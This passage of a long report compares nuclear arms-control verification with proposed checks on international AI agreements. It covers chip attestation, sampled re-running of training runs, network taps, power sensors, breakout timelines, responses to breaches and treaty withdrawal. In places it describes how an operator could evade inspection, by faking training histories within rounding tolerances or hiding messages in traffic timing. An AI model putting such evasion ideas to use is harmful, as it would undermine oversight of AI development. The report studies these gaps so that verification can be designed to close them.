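| Posts at factory gates | Whether a banned missile leaves | Treaty use: INF Treaty, START I |
| Simple neutron counts | Which missile type it is, or that an object is not nuclear | Treaty use: INF Treaty, New START |
| Cable beside a nuclear test | The yield | Demonstrated in 1988, treaty rule from 1990 |
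| Information barrier | Yes or no for each agreed property | Demonstrated only |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Whether two objects match | Laboratory test with metal cubes |

### Six layers of checks on AI computing

AI inspectors would have to check an activity that lasts for months and leaves only data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, groups the possible methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure physical traces such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Baker and his colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully.

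If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and they failed independently, together they would miss only one in 64. They are unlikely to be that independent. The taps and the sensors would both rely on secure clusters to analyse what they collect, and a state that could keep its staff silent would weaken two or three layers at once. With only three independent layers, one violation in eight would go undetected.

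Most of the technical methods use *hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, almost any change gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. A company can give inspectors the hash of a model and keep the model itself secret. If inspectors later test the model in a protected place, they can compare its hash with the original to see whether the company has swapped models.

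### Chips that sign their own records

The manufacturer fuses a cryptographic key into each Nvidia H100. The chip checks that its basic software is approved before it starts, and it can sign a report on its own state for others to check (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A treaty would need chips that also sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which model. The start-up check would then have to stop the operator from running software that skips the certificates.

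This would give inspectors the most direct view of what a chip did, but only if nobody can break the chip's security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's comparable features became known in 2024. A government that owns the chips would have far more money than a student and could take the chips apart. The country that designed the chips could also have hidden something in them. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

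Chip features could also enforce the rules. Ansari describes a design in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Whoever issues the licences could cripple a rival's data centres, so some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone withholds a licence.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Many later proposals build on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Ansari's summary, chips would save a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time and store its hash. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs, and ask the developer which training run each snapshot came from. A hash that fits no declared run would suggest a secret run.

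The developer could still invent a false history for the snapshots, so inspectors repeat some of the work. They take one saved snapshot, apply the declared code and data, and check whether they get the next snapshot. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments between snapshots, and inspectors repeat 100 at random. This takes 1% of the original compute, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. If the developer faked 5% of the segments, the inspectors would have a 99% chance of picking at least one faked segment.

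Repeating a segment rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to accept small deviations, so a developer might construct a false history that stays within them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists defences against known tricks of this kind but describes the general problem as unsolved.

Re-running declared work also doesn't show what other work was done in the same building. Inspectors would have to estimate the site's total computing and subtract the amount the declared work used, much as the IAEA balances a plant's plutonium. If their estimate were accurate only to within 5% at a site with 100,000 chips, the error over a year would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

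### Network taps, sensors and secure clusters

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an electronic version of the factory gate. A device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world hashes the contents of the traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer checks it against the declared work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

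An operator could hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in technical fields such as port numbers, so the device re-times the traffic and replaces those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. The operator watches the inspectors' line through a passive optical splitter to confirm that only hashes leave on it. The design avoids the main weakness of the sealed box because neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

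It does require guards or cameras to make sure there are no other cables. It also stops the operator only from taking out the results of secret work, not from doing the work inside. A secretly trained model of two terabytes would be hard to smuggle out, but a page of text describing a better training method might get through. Taps between the chips could expose the work itself, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware to add them.

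Sensors would measure electricity, heat or electromagnetic signals, which differ between training a model and serving users. Power readings alone cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but it also used data on network traffic and on how busy the chips and their memory were. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have begun to collect data suitable for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, including some where the operator hid training inside work declared as serving users.

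All these methods need somewhere to examine the secret data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The inspected company brings its model or training records, the inspectors bring their tests, and only the result leaves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the inspectors supply and run the computers in an inner room, while the inspected side controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The whole building acts as an information barrier. At $30,000 a chip, the 1,000 chips in the re-running example would cost $30 million, not counting the building and its security.

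Some of this equipment is now in pilot tests. Amodo, an engineering company, is testing both network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and will publish its failures and successes. Both companies develop this technology and have reason to be hopeful about it, so the team's findings will be better evidence than the companies' own accounts.

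### Asking the people who do the work

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could read in confidence what their employer had told the inspectors. They could also meet the inspectors regularly in person, so that nobody would stand out by asking for a meeting. Interviewers would keep to an agreed list of questions to protect trade secrets.

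Governments could start this almost at once, but it would be least effective against a state that vets a small team and watches the members' families. There will also be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and his colleagues suggest that developers might have to train the AI systems doing this work to report violations, though people could remove that training.

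### Readiness, time and cost

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The estimates for individual methods vary widely.

| Method | State of development | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records from chips | Partial features on current chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) | $120 billion if 4 million insecure chips need replacing (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) |
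| Re-running samples | Pilot under way, open problems in detecting fakes | No firm estimate | About 1% of the original compute in the example above |
| Tap at the data centre's entrance | Published design | A few months for a demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues) | A small team's pay and modest parts |
| Sensors | Experiments | Perhaps several months for simple devices (Harack and colleagues) | Millions of devices for precise results, far fewer at one per rack |
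| Neutral secure data centre | Concept | A few years as part of a full system | $30 million in chips for 1,000, plus building and guards |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Short | Low |

The short times cover only building a device, which attackers would then have to test before anyone installed it in hundreds of data centres. Little money has gone into this so far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware methods generally.

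### Baker's claim that preparation is enough

In 2023 Baker argued that substantial preparation would reduce the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. His argument covered checks built into the chips used for large training runs, and he considered secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents.

Baker notes that nearly all states reveal where their nuclear power facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were. If engineers can make chip inspections private and secure, companies will mainly have to tolerate strangers near their equipment, as nuclear plants already do. This argument is convincing for the location of data centres and visits to them, but weaker for what happens inside the chips. The nuclear treaties protected secrets with covers, fences and escorts, because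 inspectors could learn enough from the outside of a missile. None relied on a sealed device to examine something secret and report the result. Scientists worked on such devices for decades without getting one into a treaty, so governments have only experiments to learn from for this part of the problem.

Baker estimated that chip inspections would be about as affordable as nuclear safeguards, but his estimate leaves out the cost of making the chips trustworthy, which he hoped research would reduce. Two years later, he and his colleagues described chip security as a severe, unsolved problem and gave much more attention to separate devices. These devices would avoid the need to replace millions of chips but would give less precise results.

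Precedent is his strongest support. The IAEA inspected research reactors before whole nuclear industries, and inspectors visited medium-range missile bases before long-range ones. A modest first agreement on AI could likewise get companies used to inspectors. Methods can then move quickly into treaties, as the one tested in the Joint Verification Experiment did in a little over two years. But that treaty had been ready since 1974, and the experts who designed the CTBT's monitoring system spent two decades on it.

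So Baker's claim holds if the preparations succeed, and the most important is developing a kind of inspection that the nuclear treaties never used.

### What a rival can infer from narrow data

In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that compared AI chips with missiles and biotechnology, Daley (2026) doubts that even successful preparation would fully protect secrets. Compliance reports that contain no secrets could still show, over time, how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Gaps caused by broken equipment could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power data.

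Better AI would extract more information from the same stored reports, which would help inspectors both catch violations and spy. Daley expects the inspected state to hand over less data for fear of what it will reveal. The other side would then be less sure of compliance and ask for more access, which would increase the inspected state's fear.

Cryptography helps with only part of this. Under stated assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof limits what its own output reveals, but it cannot limit what a rival works out from other sources. In the agreement Daley considers, advance notice of a training run reveals the schedule, and no device can hide that, because early warning is the purpose of the agreement. The number of hashes the network tap sends would probably also show how busy a data centre is, unless the operator added meaningless hashes.

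The warhead comparison avoids most of this problem because inspectors ask one question about an object that does not change. AI inspectors could likewise ask for a single yes or no each year. But by then a developer might have trained the forbidden model and copied it, and Daley points out that a discovery that late would no longer serve as a warning. More frequent answers would give earlier warning but also reveal more.

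Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means that the monitoring system should separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test in advance how much information leaks when someone asks many questions and combines the answers. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six limited tasks.

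He does not show that the reports would reveal much beyond what Washington and Beijing already learn by watching each other's data centres, hiring and chip purchases. Nobody has measured how much the reports would add, which is what matters to each side. Joint trials on ordinary commercial data centres could measure it, if each side let its own analysts try to extract secrets from the reports before any military site came under the rules.

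## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a breach

No set of inspections catches every violation, and each extra check exposes more of what a country wants to keep private. Scientists can estimate what an instrument will miss, but how much undetected cheating to accept is a political decision for governments. The long argument over a nuclear test ban shows how they make it.

### Three inspections or seven

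In July 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on all nuclear tests. By late August they had agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. Underground tests were the hardest to check because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. Seismic stations all first record a push from an explosion, but when an earthquake slips along a fault, some record a push and others a pull. If the shock is small, background noise hides this first movement. The experts expected to identify most explosions above 5 kilotons, but thought that 20 to 100 earthquakes of that size each year would still look like possible tests, and that inspectors would have to visit those sites.

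American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and a panel of US scientists concluded that the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its signal some 300 times weaker. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the escape of radioactive gas. Daley describes how politicians who opposed a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while those who supported one stressed how hard cheating would be. When the United States tried the method in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker.

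The negotiators discussed a yearly quota of inspections. Suppose 70 shocks a year in the Soviet Union look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, three inspections give them a 4% chance of picking it and seven give them 10%. If the country holds five secret tests in a year, the chances of visiting at least one rise to 20% and 42%. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious shocks, and worse if they could not find the hole in the ground. Neither quota stands out as technically correct.

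The United States first asked for 20 inspections a year but had lowered its demand to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered three. Moscow feared that inspectors would spy, while President Kennedy needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. In July 1963, with the public alarmed about fallout, the governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. They could check compliance with their own sensors, without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

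### The Senate vote of 1999

The CTBT of 1996 was meant to end underground tests too. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed 67 votes in favour. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and that anyone could detect very small tests. Ten days before the vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. Much of the treaty's sensor network did not exist yet.

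Party politics also mattered. Republican leaders called the vote at short notice. Supporters knew they would lose and tried to postpone it. Better sensors might have won over some senators, but the treaty fell 19 votes short.

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, so some possible violations will always be too small for any sensor to detect. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that, with the full monitoring network running, a country could not be confident of hiding a test above one or two kilotons, even in a cavity. Supporters thought smaller tests would teach an experienced nuclear power little that endangered the United States. Opponents thought the United States would obey the ban completely while a rival might not. More precise measurements could not settle this disagreement.

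### Adequate, effective and militarily significant

American officials have set two standards for verification, *adequate* and *effective*. In 1979 the Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, defended SALT II by arguing that verification was adequate if the United States could discover cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. President Reagan's officials considered this too lax and demanded effective verification. But when Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defined "effective" for the INF Treaty in 1988, he used almost the same test, which was whether the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. The larger change was in the inspections, which were far more intrusive under the "effective" standard.

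Both definitions depend on *military significance*, meaning that a violation would change what a country could achieve in a war or a crisis. Fifty hidden missiles would have mattered little between superpowers with thousands of warheads each, but a single hidden bomb makes a large difference in a country that has promised to have none.

An AI treaty would need the same kind of judgement. Daley lists what the parties would have to settle: how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to add up a run split between sites. He expects opponents to present some demands as engineering requirements when their real purpose is to defeat the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a risk they could use this way. It warns that checks focused on AI chips would no longer work if developers could train dangerous models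 on thousands of consumer devices. Nobody could inspect every home for such training, so a government that insisted on such inspections would never sign.

Daley proposes that independent teams test such claims against scenarios the parties have agreed beforehand, disclose their funding and publish their margins of error. He admits this would not take the politics out of the decision, but it would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time agreement came close.

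### Whether more dangerous weapons get stronger checks

If governments set their standards by danger, the most dangerous weapons should have the strictest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues tested this on 31 arms control agreements in *Trust but Quantify*, a study for the Alva Myrdal Centre. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the highest weights, at 2 each. Whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover are weighted 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means count for less.

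| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran, six powers and the EU | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (unarmed observation flights) | Many | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many | 17.4 |
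| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | Many | 13.8 |

High-risk treaties score about 14 points more on average than low-risk ones, but the exceptions are large. Biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people, yet the treaty against them scores about half as much as a treaty on observation flights. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict inspections and equal ability to carry them out. That is plausible, but their treaties also covered some of the most dangerous weapons, and 31 cases are too few to cleanly separate the effect of symmetry from that of risk.

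There is reason to be cautious about the scores. They came out of a two-day research event, and the researchers chose the weights, though readers can change them in an interactive tool. The scores also describe what a treaty provides for, rather than how quickly or how often its inspectors would catch cheating. The Antarctic Treaty gives its main members' observers access to every part of the continent at any time, yet it ranks near the bottom of the table. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by certain events to be feasible sooner than deep access to models and training data.

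### Detection, response and breakout

The official definitions all include a condition about time:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Before the 2015 deal, American officials estimated that Iran needed two to three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The deal removed about two thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, which raised the estimate to at least a year. It also let the IAEA visit the enrichment plant daily.

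Suppose inspectors would have noticed a violation within 30 days before the deal and within a week under it. Restoring UN sanctions through the deal's procedure takes about 65 days. Detection and response would then have taken 95 days under the earlier conditions, longer than the breakout time of 60 to 90 days. Under the deal they would have taken 72 days, leaving more than nine months before breakout. This calculation covers only the production of material at declared plants, and Iran would still have needed to build the weapon. Restoring sanctions also would not physically stop enrichment. After the United States left the deal and Iran expanded its enrichment, American officials in 2024 put the breakout time at one or two weeks, too short for any response by sanctions.

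For AI, the simplest equivalent is the time a secret training run takes to cross an agreed limit. The table uses a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and the chip speed assumed in earlier sections. The last column shows how long training an equally capable model would take a year later if training methods had become three times as efficient.

| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Days a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 96 |
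| 50,000 | 58 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10 |

If inspectors need 30 days to notice a run and governments need another 14 to stop it, they can stop runs on the two smaller clusters today, but only on the smallest a year later. A cheater therefore has to choose between a large cluster, which is fast but conspicuous, and a small one, which is slow but may escape detection by satellite. Better methods make the small cluster more attractive by shortening its runs.

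Stopping the run is also not enough, because developers save copies of the weights as training proceeds. If a government switches off the chips three quarters of the way through, somebody can use a saved copy to finish training the model elsewhere. Inspectors would have to secure those copies too.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures breakout differently, as the time a cheat needs to overtake a rival that is still keeping a joint pause. In the paper's example, one country is six months behind and makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts a year into the pause therefore needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years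 needs 5.7. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would be enough at first, but a year later a cheat could overtake its rival before being detected.

Gan also accounts for the cost of monitoring. As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, until its cost exceeds what they gain from the pause. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 if governments need two months to respond. The pause can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot begin if monitoring costs twice as much. These dates depend on values invented for the two countries, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for setting the most important of them. The finding that the window shrinks rests on fewer assumptions, chiefly that compute keeps growing while the models stay frozen. A treaty could slow the shrinkage by limiting new chips as well as training.

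### After detection

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government considering cheating worries less about being discovered than about what the other side will do next. A government that finds a violation may dispute the evidence to avoid a crisis, or fear the expense of rearming, and its rival can count on that. Britain and France knew in the 1930s that Germany was breaking the arms limits of the Versailles Treaty but did little in response, which supports his argument.

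In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inland could also help guide defensive missiles. The Soviet Union claimed the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. The United States declared it a violation but stayed in the treaty, and in the late 1980s refused to conclude START until Moscow dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the radar broke the treaty, and the government dismantled it.

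The United States waited six years for that admission. It could safely wait because one unfinished radar could not defend the Soviet Union without many interceptor missiles, which would have taken years to build. The evidence was also a building that anyone could photograph, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations.

Russia's 9M729 cruise missile offered none of these advantages. According to American officials, Russia tested it to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and then to a shorter range from a mobile one. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so the first tests could pass as legal. The treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the violation, made its own accusations about American missile defence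 launchers in Romania, and began deploying the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the two governments for not making full use of the treaty's commission, where experts could have discussed the problem confidentially before it became a public dispute. The criticism seems fair, because the commission did not meet on the issue until November 2016. But Washington had already tried private talks for more than a year, and by 2016 Russia had a finished missile it wanted to keep. Confidential procedures work best while the violator can still give something up without losing much.

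### Agreeing the response beforehand

The Iran deal had an unusual answer to Iklé's problem. If a party complained and the dispute procedure failed, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this.

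AI proposals contain much less about what should happen after a breach is detected. Koopmanschap and Barten focus on finding and controlling chips and leave penalties to others. They do note that, as a last resort, the operator of a monitored data centre could cut the power to all its chips from a single point. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance what counts as a significant breach, and suggests graduated consequences such as stricter inspections or a suspension of market access. The following scale is an illustration based on those ideas, and its deadlines are invented.

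| Finding | Agreed response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor or gap in the records | Explanation and extra readings | 2 days |
| Declared run above the limit | Operator stops it and seals every saved copy of the weights | 1 day |
| Undeclared cluster | Operator switches it off and admits inspectors | 7 days |
| Refusal of any of these | The other country suspends market access and is free of its own limits | 14 days |

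The early steps require little sacrifice and allow for honest mistakes, so governments would probably use them. The last step is less credible. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. And a government that signed because it thought racing might be catastrophic may not want to start racing again. Gan's model includes this difficulty. With the risks in its source scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the other side cheating, so its threat to resume racing isn't credible. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. A penalty that a government could impose without resuming the race, such as cutting off trade unrelated to AI, would be more believable.

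### Designing for the worst case

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They understand that governments find this hard, because the more destructive a technology is, the less its possible victims can ignore the worst scenarios. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's capabilities also leads governments into costly reactions. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite pictures to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. Even imperfect monitoring can prevent such expensive mistakes.

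*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, because several imperfect checks can work well together. And a check does not have to catch most cheats to discourage them. In Gan's example a country values an honest pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2, and the race that follows if it gets caught at 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches:

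(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

But a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. One successful violation rarely mattered between nuclear superpowers, whereas a secret AI model that speeds up research on its successors might give its owner a lead that nobody can close. To cut the cheat's chance of success to 10%, Gan's two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either would pay for.

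The weight of this objection depends on what the agreement restricts. Without any agreement, a rival can train the same model openly and with more chips, so a missed violation is not always worse than having no treaty. If the parties only promise to announce their large training runs, a country that fails to detect a rival's secret run loses some warning but has kept developing its own models. If both have promised to stop, the honest country has halted its own development and may not be able to recover. Two governments could therefore reasonably begin with announcements under the imperfect monitoring that exists, but refuse a halt until they could detect violations much more reliably.

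## What held states to nuclear treaties, and how the treaties ended

Several nuclear agreements ended because one side withdrew while the other was still complying. Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it in 2002, and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal when the United States withdrew in 2018. A country that signs an agreement therefore risks that its rival's next government will withdraw, as well as that its rival will cheat in secret.

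### From signature to binding law

Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and even that duty ends if the country announces that it won't ratify. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present before ratifying a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote.

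Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote in two ways. The first is an *executive agreement*, which still binds the country internationally. Nixon sent the SALT I Interim Agreement to Congress as an executive agreement, so it needed only a simple majority in each house. Presidents make many executive agreements alone, but a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any binding, militarily significant limit on American forces. The second is a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not legally binding. It falls outside the 1961 law and needs no vote.

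The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin made in Shenzhen in November 2026 is a political commitment. It set no timetable for talks, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the United States, China and Russia, along with Britain and France, promised more in 2022, when they named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal.

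### The right to leave

Nearly every nuclear treaty has a withdrawal clause. Either party could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to say what those events were. The NPT, the INF Treaty and New START have almost the same wording, with three or six months' notice. Most treaties on other subjects let a state leave without giving any reason (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). The arms control clauses require a reason, but the departing state decides for itself whether the events qualify, so the main effect is that it must explain its decision publicly.

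Helfer describes a dilemma for negotiators. If exit is easy, more states will join and accept deeper limits, because they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But they will also be reluctant to rely on partners who may be gone in six months. A difficult exit has the opposite effects, and states that can't leave may cheat instead.

Some treaties also have an end date. SALT I's Interim Agreement ran for five years, and New START ran for ten and could be extended once, by up to five. A government that dislikes such a treaty can wait for it to expire. The NPT originally had a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

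The American Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the country's defence treaty with Taiwan under its one-year notice clause, without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the president and Congress should settle such a dispute politically. Justice Powell thought the case premature, because Congress as a whole had not opposed Carter. Only Justice Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end the treaty, based on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments.

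Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own. When 32 members of the House sued over the ABM Treaty in 2002, a federal court dismissed that case too. *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, concludes that historical practice supports the president's power to withdraw. It also argues that the Senate's original approval usually survives, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. This would help only where the other parties have kept the treaty going, so it would not help with a treaty between two countries, which ends when either one leaves.

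Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. A 2019 law required the government to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without giving Congress that warning, and called the requirement unconstitutional. A law of December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is unclear whether the courts would uphold it.

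### What two thirds of the Senate costs

Republican presidents have generally found it easier than Democrats to win the Senate's approval. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain this with a mathematical model and a comparison of four agreements. In the model, each politician judges a level of military spending by this formula:

satisfaction = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

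Here m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about power over the rival. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut both to 20%. If the rival complies, the balance of power stays the same and everyone gains 0.05. If the rival secretly stays at 25%, the president's country still saves 0.05 but loses power worth 0.056 × g. A president with a g of 0.8 would still come out slightly ahead, so he might sign a treaty with a rival that would cheat. A more hawkish president, with a g of 1.2, would lose. Most senators know less about the rival than the president does, but they can take the hawk's signature as evidence that the deal is safe.

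A dovish president can get around this problem by persuading a respected hawk in the Senate, who has seen the same intelligence, to endorse the treaty. The hawk will usually want more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover in return. Other senators can still trust the endorsement, because the hawk would have demanded much more to support a dangerous treaty.

| Agreement | President | What he conceded | Senate vote |
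|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (both agreements) | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway | 88 to 2 |
| SALT II | Carter, Democrat | A rise in defence spending of about 4% | None |
| SORT | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | 95 to 0 |
| New START | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71 to 26 |

Carter came closer to winning Senate approval for the SALT II treaty than most people remember. His main hope was Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Carter had proposed to raise military spending by 3% a year after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues asked for 4 to 5%. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November 1979, and in mid-December Carter offered around 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty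 aside.

Obama first sought support for New START from Jon Kyl, a Republican who had long opposed arms control treaties. Kyl decided against the treaty even after Obama had raised his offer of funding for nuclear modernisation from $80 billion to about $85 billion. Obama kept the offer open and won over another Republican, Bob Corker. The modernisation he agreed to in exchange for the treaty continued after New START expired, and the weapons will last for decades.

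Two pairs of cases are thin evidence. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that both Democrats also faced worse relations with Moscow than their Republican counterparts. New START also included a new inspection system that senators could dispute, while SORT relied on an old one. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) offers better evidence for part of the argument. Its survey experiments asked Americans about fictional presidents who made conciliatory offers to an adversary, and hawks won more approval than doves for the same policy. It is uncertain how much this matters for treaties, because few voters follow them. In a Pew poll shortly before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

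### How eight commitments ended

The dates below show how long each country observed the commitment. The last column is a judgement about why the commitment ended, based on the cases that follow.

| Commitment | Form | Stated reason for ending it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979–1986 | Signed, never ratified | Soviet violations | Changed rivalry stopped ratification, and a new government later dropped the limits |
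| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994–2002 | Political commitment | Secret uranium enrichment | Violation, with a new government less willing to repair the deal |
| North Korea's NPT membership, 1985–2003 | Ratified treaty | American threats and IAEA bias | Violation by North Korea itself |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Ratified treaty | Missiles in the hands of terrorists and smaller states | New government |
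| American part in the Iran deal, 2015–2018 | Political commitment | Expiring limits, Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region | New government |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Ratified treaty | A banned Russian missile | Violation, with China's missiles as a further motive |
| American part in Open Skies, 2002–2020 | Ratified treaty | Russian restrictions on flights | New government |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Ratified treaty with an end date | No limits on China or on Russia's other weapons | Changed rivalry |

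### SALT II and the North Korean freeze

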